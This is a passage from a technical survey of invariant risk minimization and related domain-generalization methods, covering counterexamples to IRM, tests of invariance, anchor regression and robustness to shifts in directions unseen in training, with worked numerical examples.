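### Diversity matters more than number

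*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of how different the environments must be. Its main model has d inputs. The invariant features occupy k dimensions, and the remaining d − k features are effects of Y whose strength can differ between environments. If their strength is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant features. If the differences between environments span all d − k dimensions of these effects, the invariant features are identifiable, barring exact coincidences. Spanning them takes at least d − k + 1 environments, or six for ten inputs and five invariant dimensions.

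The amount of data required also depends on the size of the differences, which they call γ. If the differences are about equally large in all directions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E_tr|·γ²),

where |E_tr| is the number of training environments. Doubling the number of environments halves this requirement, while doubling the differences between them reduces it to a quarter. A few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. In simulations with 20 inputs, four of them invariant, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20% to 100%.

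Their results on image datasets are harder to interpret. On CelebA, a collection of portraits, IRM's accuracy for the worst group rose from 82% to 90% when they moved from "low" to "high" diversity. But they did this by removing most of the link between the label and the misleading feature, which also raised ERM's accuracy from 76% to 89%, so IRM's lead shrank from six points to one. The simulations are better evidence for the theory, because there the researchers could vary γ on its own.

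Even when the environments are diverse enough, an algorithm may not find the invariant features in a reasonable time. Zhou and colleagues construct cases with only two environments in which exhaustive search would succeed with a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm would succeed if, as they assume, a certain other problem is intractable. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

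If invariant risk minimization performs poorly, it helps to measure how much the training environments differ before concluding that the algorithm is at fault. For each feature, one computes its correlation with the target in every training environment and subtracts the lowest value from the highest. If these differences are small, more varied environments will usually help more than more data from similar ones. Large differences are a good sign, but a small difference for a single feature is ambiguous, because the feature may be stable or the training environments may not include the change that would disturb it.

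### Environments built around a known shortcut

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) shows how well IRM can do on text when researchers control the variation. The researchers created misleading features in three datasets of book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They used three methods: making the feature depend on the label, giving both a hidden common cause, and selecting examples in which the two agreed. With the first and third methods, the feature agreed with the label in 70% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test environment.

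IRM was more accurate than ERM on the test data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It was less accurate on data like the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which makes the comparison clean but leaves out the overfitting that Yoshida and Slavakis describe. Grunenwald's team notes that IRM does not need the shortcut to be labeled, but does need the data to be divided in a way that shows how the shortcut varies. In their experiments, this division came from people who had put the shortcut there.

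In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, Dranker, He and Belinkov had earlier tested IRM on increasingly natural data, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In a toy version with single letters, IRM classified every test case correctly and ERM classified none correctly. They then added misleading tokens to real sentences and trained BERT, a large language model of the time. When the tokens always pointed to a wrong answer in the test data, IRM was right 83.5% of the time and ERM 79.2%, compared with 88.9% for a model trained without the tokens. The advantage was small partly because the sentences were better predictors than the tokens, so ERM did not rely on the tokens alone.

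Dranker and colleagues had to build the environments themselves for naturally occurring shortcuts, such as negation words that suggest a contradiction. They trained a model on only the misleading feature, sorted the examples by whether this model classified them correctly, and mixed them in different proportions. This method requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM brought little benefit when Dranker and colleagues instead used the natural genres of the texts as environments. Even with environments built for the purpose, IRM tended to beat ERM only when the shortcut was common and strong and the training set was large.

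## Predictors that are invariant in training and fail in new environments

In Colored MNIST, two training environments were enough to expose colour as unreliable because colour is a single environmental feature. When there are many such features, some combination of them may, by coincidence, have the same relation to the target in every training environment. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski build predictors from such combinations. These predictors meet IRM's condition exactly or very nearly in training and have lower training error than the predictor IRM should find, but they fail in new environments.

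### A model with two kinds of features

In their model, the label Y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Each example has two groups of features:

- The invariant features z_c follow a normal distribution with mean Y·μ_c and variance σ_c², which are the same in every environment.
- The d_e environmental features z_e follow a normal distribution with mean Y·μ_e and variance σ_e², and both μ_e and σ_e² can change between environments.

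The environmental features of positive examples scatter around μ_e, and those of negative examples around −μ_e. The learner receives a function of the invariant and environmental features, such as an image, from which a suitable representation could recover both. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from every training environment, so the failures in the linear case are not due to a shortage of examples.

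If a feature has mean Y·m and variance s², its best weight is 2m/s². The best weights on the invariant features are therefore the same everywhere. The true invariant predictor is the one that uses all of these features and nothing else. It has the lowest possible worst-case risk if μ_e can take any value.

### Fewer environments than environmental features

Suppose the learner receives a linear mixture of the features and uses a linear representation. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, barring exact coincidences, IRM's best solution is then the true invariant predictor if and only if there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, some representation that includes environmental features also meets IRM's condition and has a lower risk.

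Consider two environmental features with unit variance, whose means are (1, 0)·Y in one training environment and (0, 1)·Y in the other. The best weights are (2, 0) in the first environment and (0, 2) in the second, so a representation that keeps both features separately is not invariant. A representation that keeps only their sum divided by √2 is invariant across the two environments, because this quantity has mean 0.71·Y, variance 1 and a best weight of about 1.41 in both. In a third environment with mean (−1, 0)·Y, its relation to the label reverses and its best weight is about −1.41.

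We can see the effect on the error rate by adding one invariant feature with mean 0.5·Y and unit variance, and making both labels equally common.

| Features used | Error in both training environments | Error in the third environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 31% | 31% |
| Projection | 24% | 76% |
| Both | 19% | 61% |

All three options meet IRM's condition in training, so IRM picks the last one, which has the lowest training error. If the training data had included the third environment, no projection would have worked. A projection's mean would have to be the same for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which requires both features to have zero weight.

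The theorem needs a correction when the variances differ between environments, because its proof relies on a condition about the variances that cannot hold with exactly d_e + 1 environments. Suppose the one environmental feature has mean Y and variance 1 in one environment and mean 1.5·Y and variance 2 in the other, and the invariant feature is the same as before. The score 1.618·z_c + z_e then has a best weight of exactly 1 in both environments. It errs 17% and 14% of the time, compared with 31% for the invariant feature alone, so IRM selects it even though there are more environments than environmental features. A third environment would almost always rule it out. With unequal variances, the number of environments must therefore exceed d_e + 1 rather than d_e, which makes little practical difference.

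A predictor may reach a low training error without using the invariant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated how many environments it takes before a predictor that uses only environmental features does worse in training than the true invariant predictor. With unit variances, it took roughly the number of environmental features minus the number of invariant features, or about 90 environments for 100 environmental and 10 invariant features.

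They also trained IRM on data with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, and the environmental ones allowed 99.8% as long as their relation to the label did not change. With up to six training environments, IRM usually performed like ERM and failed badly when that relation reversed. With seven or more, it did much better after the reversal.

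### A nonlinear predictor that switches rules

For nonlinear representations, adding environments does not remove the wrong predictors one by one. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this with a predictor that behaves differently near the training data and far from it. With unit variances, it works as follows:

1. Draw a ball of radius √(ε·d_e) around each training mean μ_e and around its mirror image −μ_e, where ε is a number above 1.
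2. If an input's environmental features lie inside any of these balls, ignore them and predict from the invariant features.
3. If they lie outside all the balls, predict from all features with the weights that ERM would choose.

With d_e = 100, the environmental features of a typical input are about 10 away from their mean. For ε = 2 the radius is 14.1, so almost every training input falls inside a ball. The share that falls outside is at most

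exp(−d_e·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8) = exp(−12.5),

or about 4 in a million. On all other training inputs, this predictor is identical to the true invariant predictor.

The difference barely changes the IRMv1 penalty, which shrinks with the square of the share of inputs outside the balls. The reduction in risk from using ERM's rule on those inputs shrinks only in proportion to that share. For a fixed penalty weight λ, the switching predictor can therefore achieve a lower IRMv1 objective than the true invariant predictor once d_e is large enough. Methods that penalize differences in risk between environments have the same problem, because only the few inputs outside the balls can cause such differences.

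Suppose all the training means are close to (1, 1, ..., 1) and a new environment has mean (−3, −3, ..., −3). The new mean is about 20 away from the centre of the nearest balls, so almost none of the new inputs fall inside them. The predictor therefore applies ERM's weights, which are about 2 on each environmental feature, and gets nearly every label wrong. More generally, if the new environment is distant enough and the reversal is strong enough, the theorem gives an error above 97.5% minus a small term for inputs that still fall inside a ball.

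Testing the predictor on an exact reversal of a training environment, with mean (−1, −1, ..., −1), would not reveal the problem. The inputs would fall inside the mirrored balls, where the predictor uses only the invariant features, so it could appear safe.

More data from the same environments barely helps, because nearly all the new inputs fall inside the same balls. With 100 environmental features, the switching predictor and the true invariant predictor would differ on average on at most one input in a sample of 270,000. With 200 features, a sample would need at least 72 billion inputs to contain one such input on average.

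New environments help more because they add new balls. If the balls covered the whole space of possible environments, the switching predictor would have no environment left to fail in. But every new environment would then resemble one in the training data, and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that either ERM or minimizing the largest training risk should then do just as well as IRM. Covering the space is also infeasible if environments can vary in all 100 directions. A region with twice the radius of one ball has 2^100 times its volume, so covering it takes at least 2^100 balls, about 10^30.

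### What the practical penalty lets through

Even with enough environments, the practical version of IRM can choose a predictor that is not invariant. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, each of which agrees or disagrees with the label. Shape agrees 90% of the time in every environment, while colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. The label is +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared difference between the label and the predictor's output.

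| Method | Loss, colour agrees 80% | Loss, colour agrees 75% | Loss, colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 does worse than ERM in the test environment. Its predictor outputs 0.96 when shape and colour both point to +1, and 0.29 when shape points to +1 and colour to −1. In both training environments, 0.96 is too high and 0.29 is too low. These errors cancel, so scaling all outputs up or down would not reduce the loss, and the penalty is zero. IRM's original condition excludes this predictor because the best output for each case differs between the environments.

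Adding more environments does not solve this problem. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different environments of this kind are enough to determine which predictors meet either condition in all such environments. IRMv1 selects the same predictor however many environments one adds, as long as colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each.

The practical harm in this example is limited because the ERM, IRM and IRMv1 predictors all label by shape. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and they differ only in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM.

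### Choosing between two real invariances

IRM can also choose badly between predictors that are invariant across all environments. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two inputs, X1 and X2, that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the expected label is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone. The expected label given both inputs changes between environments, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them.

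When X1 or X2 is 0, it gives no information about the label. X1 is 0 a third of the time in every environment, so its predictor always has a loss of 0.47. X2 is 0 more often in some environments than in others, so the loss of its predictor ranges from about 0.455, when X2 is almost never 0, to 0.5, when it is almost always 0. If X2 is 0 less than a third of the time in all the training environments, IRM chooses X2, even though X1 has the lower worst-case risk.

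The invariance still holds here. The bound in Arjovsky's thesis avoids the problem by requiring a low training error at every value of the representation, a requirement X2 does not meet at 0. One could also require the joint distribution of the label and the representation to be the same in every environment, but Kamath and colleagues consider this too strict. For example, it is impossible when label frequencies differ between environments.

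Methods that look for equal risk can make the opposite mistake and reject a real invariance when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a diagnostic rule based on smoking is wrong for 10% of non-smokers and 30% of smokers at every hospital. Its error is 14% at a hospital where a fifth of the patients smoke and 22% at one where three fifths do. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing the risks only after reweighting the patients so that the invariant features have the same distribution at each hospital. The paper proves that this removes the environmental features in a linear model, but the theorem still requires more environments than environmental features.

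### How much the counterexamples prove

The constructions show that bad solutions exist and can score well, but not that training will find them. A neural network seems unlikely to learn a predictor that switches rules at the edge of a 100-dimensional ball. In the experiment with six environmental features, IRM occasionally found the invariant solution with only six environments, although a predictor that used environmental features had a better score. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that the optimizer missed the better-scoring predictor because, when the number of environments equals the number of environmental features (d_e), the bad solution is a single point rather than a range.

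But in the same experiment, IRM often ended up at the ERM solution instead of the good solution unless the researchers carefully tuned λ and the size of the training steps. Anyone who relies on training to avoid the bad optimum therefore needs evidence about the particular training procedure, not just the IRM objective.

Kamath and colleagues object that the environments in the nonlinear example barely overlap, so the representation can memorize the training environments. This is a fair limit on the result, but whether the predictor fails depends on the overlap between the training environments and the new one. In the example with training means near (1, 1, ..., 1), the training environments overlap heavily with one another, and the predictor still fails at (−3, −3, ..., −3). If the new environment's inputs had fallen inside the balls, the predictor would have behaved as intended.

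Stronger assumptions about the data can greatly reduce the number of environments required. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) keeps the linear Gaussian model but looks directly for the directions in which the data change. Its method based on means needs d_e + 1 environments, while its method based on variances needs only a fixed number, however large d_e is. If σ_e² differs between two environments, the spread of the data for a given label changes in exactly the environmental directions, so comparing the spreads reveals them all. This would not help in the example with the diagonal projection, where the variances are equal. *Iterative Feature Matching* uses a variant of the model in which the required number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d_e.

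These methods work because they make extra assumptions about what changes, and those assumptions can also fail in new environments. If an environmental feature's mean changes across the training environments but its variance does not, a method that compares variances will wrongly classify the feature as invariant.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) shows that in linear classification, no method can guarantee success in new environments unless the invariant features there take only values that the training environments cover. Linear classification needs this restriction, unlike linear regression, because many different boundaries can separate the same two groups of training examples.

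*Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) proves a bound on how much performance can change in a new environment, assuming that, for each label, the learned representation has the same distribution there as in training. The switching predictor may not satisfy this assumption, because its representation changes as soon as the inputs leave the balls.

### When an invariance extends to unseen environments

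Kamath and colleagues also give conditions under which a predictor that is invariant in training stays invariant in new environments. Suppose that a single number θ determines the environment and that inputs and labels have finitely many possible values. If we assume only that their probabilities change continuously with θ, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough to guarantee this. In their example, the training data cover every θ between 0 and 1/4, but a predictor that is invariant over this range is not invariant beyond it.

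If the probabilities are analytic functions of θ, they have a convergent power series around every point, so their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. Almost any two different training environments are then enough for the original version of IRM to identify the predictors that are invariant for all θ. The proof for the practical version requires a whole range of training environments. Colored MNIST's probabilities are analytic because they are linear in the rate at which colour agrees with the label.

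Training data cannot show whether the probabilities are analytic, because an analytic function and one that starts to differ from it at θ = 1/4 can be identical on all the training environments. Justifying the assumption requires knowing how the environments arise.

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a simple set of candidate rules does not remove the need for such knowledge. In its theory, a domain is a set of inputs, and the correct label of an input never changes. The learner sees the labels of all inputs in a finite set, which grows in steps and would eventually include every input. This sequence of sets is called a hierarchy. The question is whether some fixed number of steps is enough to identify the correct rule exactly, whichever candidate is correct and whatever the hierarchy.

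For yes-or-no labels and more than two candidate rules, the answer is yes only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The proof is short. Any three yes-or-no rules include two that agree on a given input. With infinitely many inputs, some pair of rules must therefore agree on infinitely many of them, and a hierarchy can begin with as many of these as one likes. Until it reaches an input on which the two rules differ, no learner can tell them apart. (With only two candidates, a fixed number of steps suffices exactly when they agree on finitely many inputs.)

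For example, suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the candidate rules are "divisible by 2", "divisible by 4" and "divisible by 6". All three rules give "no" for every odd number, so even a billion odd training examples cannot distinguish them. The correct labels for 1, 2, 3 and 4 are enough to identify which of the three rules is right.

The result rules out a guarantee that holds for every hierarchy. Yang and colleagues prove that if the hierarchy is known and there are finitely many candidates, some number of steps suffices for all of them. With countably many candidates, a learner can still eventually identify each one, but the number of steps depends on which one is correct. Allowing a small error does not make the guarantee independent of the hierarchy. Training on random inputs works for finitely many candidates if every input has some chance of appearing, but it can fail if some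 inputs never appear.

### Testing a learned representation

*CRIC* (Tang and Liu, 2024) proposes a score for how invariant a trained predictor's representation is. For each pair of training environments, the score compares the average label in one environment with the average prediction that the best rule from the other environment makes there. It then divides the total squared difference by the same quantity for the unprocessed inputs. A score of 0 is supposed to mean perfect invariance, and ERM scores 1.

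Tang and Liu acknowledge that a constant representation also scores 0, so they recommend considering accuracy as well. A more serious problem is that a relationship can reverse completely without changing the averages. In world B of the coat-colour example, half the animals are cows and half are dark in all three countries. The average label and the average prediction are therefore the same in every country, so the score's numerator is zero for coat colour even if the third country is included.

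The proposed way of estimating the score has a separate flaw. It applies one trained predictor to the inputs of both environments and reweights one set of inputs to match the other. With correct weights, the predictor's average output is the same for both sets, whether or not the predictor is invariant. The averages of the unprocessed inputs are also equal, so with more data the estimate becomes a ratio of two sampling errors. The scores that Tang and Liu report for IRMv1 on US stock data (0.17 in the training years and 0.36 in later years) are therefore not evidence of invariance.

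A test of invariance can also measure the wrong part of a representation. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) extends a representation with coordinates that the prediction rule ignores. This changes how invariant the representation appears under image transformations such as flips and crops, but does not change any predictions. A test should therefore examine how the label relates to the parts of the representation that the predictor uses.

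A test of invariance needs some tolerance, because sampling noise destroys exact invariance. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the practical version of IRM finds the right predictor and shifted the agreement rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point. After the shift, only the predictor that always outputs 0 satisfied the exact condition. But any test tolerant enough for real data will also accept the switching predictor, which differs from the true invariant predictor on at most 4 in a million training inputs.

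Suppose a team fixes its representation and then collects 1,000 new examples with the same value of the representation from each of two training environments. If 75% of the examples from each environment are positive, the true percentages differ by less than about 4 points, with 95% confidence. This establishes approximate invariance for that value between those two environments. The team can extend the result to other values and environments it has observed by repeating the test and correcting for the number of tests.

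The diagonal projection would pass this test with any amount of data, because its relation to the label is the same in the two environments with means (1, 0) and (0, 1). Labelled data from the environment with mean (−1, 0) would show that the relation reverses there. Without such data, the team can extend the certificate to that environment only by assuming something about how environments vary, and the assumption has to rule out this kind of reversal.

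## Anchor regression: shifts limited to the directions seen in training

The diagonal projection failed because the new environment moved the features in a way that the two training environments had not. One response is to assume that new environments may differ by more than the training environments do, but only in the same directions. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) builds a prediction method on this assumption. The user chooses how much larger the differences may become, so the predictor only has to withstand shifts up to that size, unlike the causal rule, which has to withstand shifts of any size.

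### The model and the objective

In anchor regression, the inputs X, the target Y and the hidden variables H follow linear structural equations and may influence each other in any direction. The anchor A is a recorded variable that influences the others, but none of them influences it. It can be a label for the environment, such as the hospital, or a measured quantity, such as the date. The anchor adds a shift MA to the equations, where the matrix M determines how strongly the anchor shifts each variable. A new environment has a different shift, v, but the same coefficients and noise distribution.

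The shift may act on Y and H as well as on X. Unlike invariant causal prediction, anchor regression therefore allows the target's equation to change, as long as the change only adds something to Y and the training environments also differ in this way.

Suppose the anchor is a label for the environment and all variables have an overall mean of zero. Anchor regression then chooses the weights b that

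minimize (sum of squared errors) + (γ − 1)·Σ n_e·(average error in e)²,

where the second sum runs over the training environments and n_e is the number of examples in e. With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. With γ = 0 it ignores differences between the environments' averages. As γ grows without limit, the rule has to bring the average error in every environment as close to zero as possible, which economists know as instrumental-variables regression.

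The penalty works because the model is linear. A shift three times as large as the one in training makes the average error three times as large and its square nine times as large, but leaves the scatter around the average unchanged. Multiplying the squared average errors by γ therefore gives the risk under shifts √γ times as large as those in training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective, divided by the number of examples, equals the worst-case risk over all shifts v with

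vvᵀ ⪯ γ·M·E[AAᵀ]·Mᵀ,

which means that in no direction may the squared shift exceed γ times its training average. In a direction where the training environments do not differ, this average is zero, so the set contains no shift in that direction for any γ.

### An example with one input

Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example that resembles the earlier one about a job-training programme. Two regions, A = 1 and A = −1, differ in how many people attend:

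- H (motivation) = noise with variance 1
- X (attendance) = A + H + noise with variance 1
- Y (earnings) = X + 2H + noise with variance 1

The best weight on X is 1 + 2/(γ + 2). If attendance in a new region shifts by t, a rule with weight b has a squared error of (1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

| Rule | Weight on X | Error, t = 0 | Error, t = 1.8 | Error, t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
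| γ = 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| γ → ∞ (causal effect) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The weight for γ = 5 has the lowest worst-case error of any weight for shifts of up to √5, or about 2.2. It is more accurate than the causal rule until the shift reaches about 3.5. Someone who expects moderate shifts therefore loses accuracy by using the causal effect, even if they know it exactly.

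### Why the causal effect need not be known

Now suppose that the regions differ in average motivation instead, so that H = A + noise and X = H + noise, while the equation for Y stays the same. The effect of attendance on earnings is still 1, but anchor regression's weight on attendance now rises with γ, from 2 at γ = 0 towards 3. For new regions where motivation shifts by t, the four anchor rules have the same errors as in the table. The causal rule has an error of 5 + 4t², which is 105 at t = 5. It is worse than least squares at every t because it does not use attendance as evidence of motivation.

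The causal coefficients are not identifiable here. The training data would look exactly the same if the causal effect were 3 instead of 1, the regions differed only in attendance, and some hidden variable raised attendance but lowered earnings. The worst-case risk is still identifiable, because both explanations imply the same error for every weight b when the regional difference grows. The same weight is therefore optimal under both, so anchor regression does not require knowing which one is true.

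The assumption is partly testable. If the environments differ in more independent directions than there are inputs, there may be no linear rule with zero average error in all of them, and then every rule's worst-case risk grows without limit as γ does. With fewer directions than inputs, a linear rule with zero average error in every environment nearly always exists, so finding one is not evidence that the model is right.

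### Other sets with the same limit

Anchor regression with environment labels uses only differences in averages between environments. In the earlier example, X1 had a variance of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, but all averages were zero. The penalty would therefore be zero for every rule, and the method would reduce to least squares. Distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), a method by Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, also uses differences in variance. It needs a reference environment to measure shifts in the others.

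*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) uses no causal model. For each of two training environments, it computes a matrix of the average squares and products of all inputs and the target. A new environment is allowed if its matrix stays below the mean of the two training matrices plus γ/2 times a matrix built from the size of the difference between them. The worst-case risk over these environments is the average training risk plus γ/2 times a penalty, which is zero for rules whose risk has the same gradient in both training environments.

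This set can leave out one of the training environments. Suppose Y = X + noise, and both X and the noise have variance 1 in the first environment and variance 4 in the second. Predicting Y with X gives mean squared errors of 1 and 4. The penalty is zero, so the formula gives a worst-case risk of 2.5 for every γ, although the error in the second environment is 4.

Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, consider weighted combinations of the training distributions. The weights sum to 1 but may be negative, so the combinations can extrapolate beyond the training environments. They point out that those environments must show the shift of interest. If an input has the same average in all of them, it has that average in every combination.

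In all these methods, a larger γ enlarges the set of shifts only along the differences seen in training. If an input's distribution stayed the same throughout training, none of them protects the predictor against a later shift in that input.

### Adding the directions never seen in training

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask what is the best that any method can do when such a shift is possible. In their model,

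X_e = A_e + η and Y_e = β*ᵀX_e + ξ,

where A_e is the shift in environment e and the noise terms η and ξ may be correlated because of hidden common causes. The coefficients β* and the distribution of the noise are the same everywhere. One training environment, the reference, has no shift. Unlike anchor regression, the model allows no shifts in the target or the hidden variables.

Comparing an environment with the reference reveals β* only along the directions that shifted. The average of X times Y changes by the second moment of the shift multiplied by β*, so the part of β* along an unshifted direction does not affect the change. β_S denotes the part of β* that the training data determine. The rest is only partially identifiable, since many values fit the data equally well.

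The user states the assumption about new environments as an upper bound on the second moment of the test shift:

M_test = γ·M_seen + γ′·RRᵀ.

M_seen covers the directions that shifted in training, as in anchor regression. The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors for the new directions, and γ′ is the largest mean squared shift allowed along each. When γ′ = 0, the worst-case risk is identifiable, and anchor regression and DRIG already solve the problem.

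With γ′ above zero, the worst-case risk also depends on the unidentified part of β*. The user therefore has to supply a limit C on the length of the whole vector β*. The unidentified part can then be no longer than C_ker = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²). Kostin and colleagues take the worst case over both the test shift and the coefficients that fit the training data. For a rule with weights b, the result is

γ′(C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)² + γ(β_S − b)ᵀM_seen(β_S − b) + R_0(b),

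where R_0(b) is the ordinary risk in the reference environment and ‖Rᵀb‖ is the size of the weights along the new directions.

The first term comes from the error that a shift causes. If an input shifts by δ, the target moves by δ times the true coefficient and the prediction by δ times the weight, so the error changes by δ times the difference between the two. In a new direction, the true coefficient can be anything up to C_ker in size. In the worst case, it has size C_ker and the opposite sign to the weight, which makes the difference C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖. Squaring this and multiplying by the mean squared shift gives the penalty. The second term comes from the same reasoning, but with known true coefficients.

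### An example with one unseen direction

Suppose there are two inputs and only the first shifted in training. The identified coefficients are (1, 0), C_ker = 1 and γ′ = 4, so the second input may shift by 2. A rule that gives the second input a weight of 0.5 has a penalty of 4 × (1 + 0.5)² = 9. With a weight of 0, the penalty is 4 × 1² = 4.

To see the whole trade-off, suppose also that both inputs have a variance of 1 in the reference environment and are uncorrelated, and that Y − X1 has a variance of 1.25 and a covariance of 0.5 with X2. Least squares then gives X2 a weight of 0.5 and has an error of 1 in the reference environment, while leaving X2 out gives 1.25. The true coefficient of X2 could be anything from −1 to 1, with hidden common causes accounting for the rest of the covariance. When X2 shifts by 2, the errors are as follows:

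| True coefficient of X2 | Total error, weight 0.5 | Total error, weight 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 5.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.25 |

A weight of 0 has the lowest possible worst-case error, but if the true coefficient is 1, using X2 would cut the error by more than half.

Anchor regression gives X2 a weight of 0.5 here for every γ, because its penalty depends only on the weight of X1. Raising γ therefore does not protect against a shift in X2.

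With a smaller γ′, the best rule is a compromise. At γ′ = 0.25 it gives X2 a weight of 0.2, and from γ′ = 0.5 upwards it ignores X2 completely. Kostin and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general. Above it, the best predictor "abstains" in the new directions, meaning that it still makes a prediction for every case but doesn't use the inputs' variation along those directions. Its worst-case risk still grows in proportion to γ′, because a shift that the predictor ignores may still change the target.

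In this example, a bound that wrongly rules out a shift in X2 can increase the error more than a bound that allows for a shift that never comes. Wrongly ruling out the shift can lead to an error of 10 instead of 5.25, while preparing for it needlessly raises the error from 1 to 1.25. The increase from needless preparation would be larger if X2 were more strongly correlated with the target.

### Predicting gene activity

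Kostin and colleagues tested their estimator on measurements of gene activity in single human cells. In some of the cells, biologists had suppressed one particular gene. The researchers set up 28 prediction problems, each with a different target gene that is always active in untreated cells and three closely associated genes as inputs.

For each problem, they built three training sets, each containing the 10,691 untreated cells and 20 cells with one of the three input genes suppressed. The test sets drew on two groups: other cells with the same gene suppressed, and cells with one of the other two input genes suppressed. The second group, which represents unseen directions, made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the mix. They also varied the strength of the shift by starting with the cells closest to the untreated average and then adding more distant ones.

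With no unseen directions, anchor regression and DRIG did best. Once a third of the test cells came from unseen directions, both did worse than least squares, and the new estimator did better than either. Its lead grew with the share of unseen directions. The errors of the older invariance-based methods, including invariant causal prediction, rose considerably as the shifts became stronger, while the new estimator's error stayed fairly stable.

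The theory predicts this change in ranking, and it appeared even though real data need not be linear. The size of anchor regression's shortfall is less informative, because the researchers set γ = 50 for anchor regression, DRIG and their own estimator, and C_ker = 1, without tuning. Anchor regression with γ = 1 is least squares, so a smaller γ would have brought it closer to least squares on the unseen directions but made it somewhat less accurate on the seen ones. The experiment also suits the model because every intervention acted on an input and none on the target.

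### Choosing γ

If the coefficients for γ = 0 and γ → ∞ are the same, every γ in between also gives those coefficients, so the choice of γ doesn't matter. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that the resulting prediction rule has the same risk under any shift in the directions seen in training, and that under further conditions its coefficients are causal effects.

Otherwise, γ should reflect how much larger future shifts may be than those in training. If all variables are Gaussian, γ = 3.84 minimizes the 95% quantile of the error across values of the anchor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against relying on this result for real data and prefer cross-validation, training on some environments and picking the γ that does best on others. They tried this with 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, using the weather as input and each day as an environment. For the 90% quantile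 of the daily error, the best γ was about 2, and the error was 10% lower than with least squares.

Cross-validation relies on future differences being similar to those among the training environments. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, give an example where this fails, using records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases on three continents. They trained on six databases and set aside three as especially unusual, including one from a Chinese children's hospital. Leaving out one training database at a time usually led to a γ between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for databases like the six but too small for the three unusual ones, where robustness mattered most.

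The gains were modest even with a well-chosen γ. The squared error in predicting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, fell by about 1% for several databases and by about 3% for the children's hospital. These percentages somewhat understate the benefit, because for some databases a model trained only on local patients needed about twice as many patients to match the anchor model as to match the version without the anchor penalty. For the children's hospital, however, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched the anchor model.

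Londschien and colleagues also found two obstacles to setting γ from knowledge of shift size. First, when they made the ordinary penalty on large coefficients ten times stronger, the best γ fell to about a tenth of its previous value, so in practice γ does not measure shift size alone. Second, the theory assumes equal noise everywhere, but some hospitals' patients were harder to predict than others', and these differences were much larger than the gains from anchor regression. The hospital with the largest error is therefore not necessarily the one with the largest shift, which makes it hard to choose γ by looking at the worst case.

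Berarducci and colleagues choose γ by minimizing their penalty term on held-out data from the same two environments. With unlimited data, this term can only shrink as γ grows, so the procedure would always select the largest γ. It selects a moderate value, such as 9.2 in one of their simulations, because of sampling noise, so the choice doesn't indicate how large future shifts will be.

### Choosing γ′ and C_ker

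Cross-validation on the training environments cannot determine γ′ or C_ker, because both concern directions in which those environments do not differ. Kostin and colleagues leave the choice of C to the user and suggest allowing for shifts in every unseen direction if nothing more is known.

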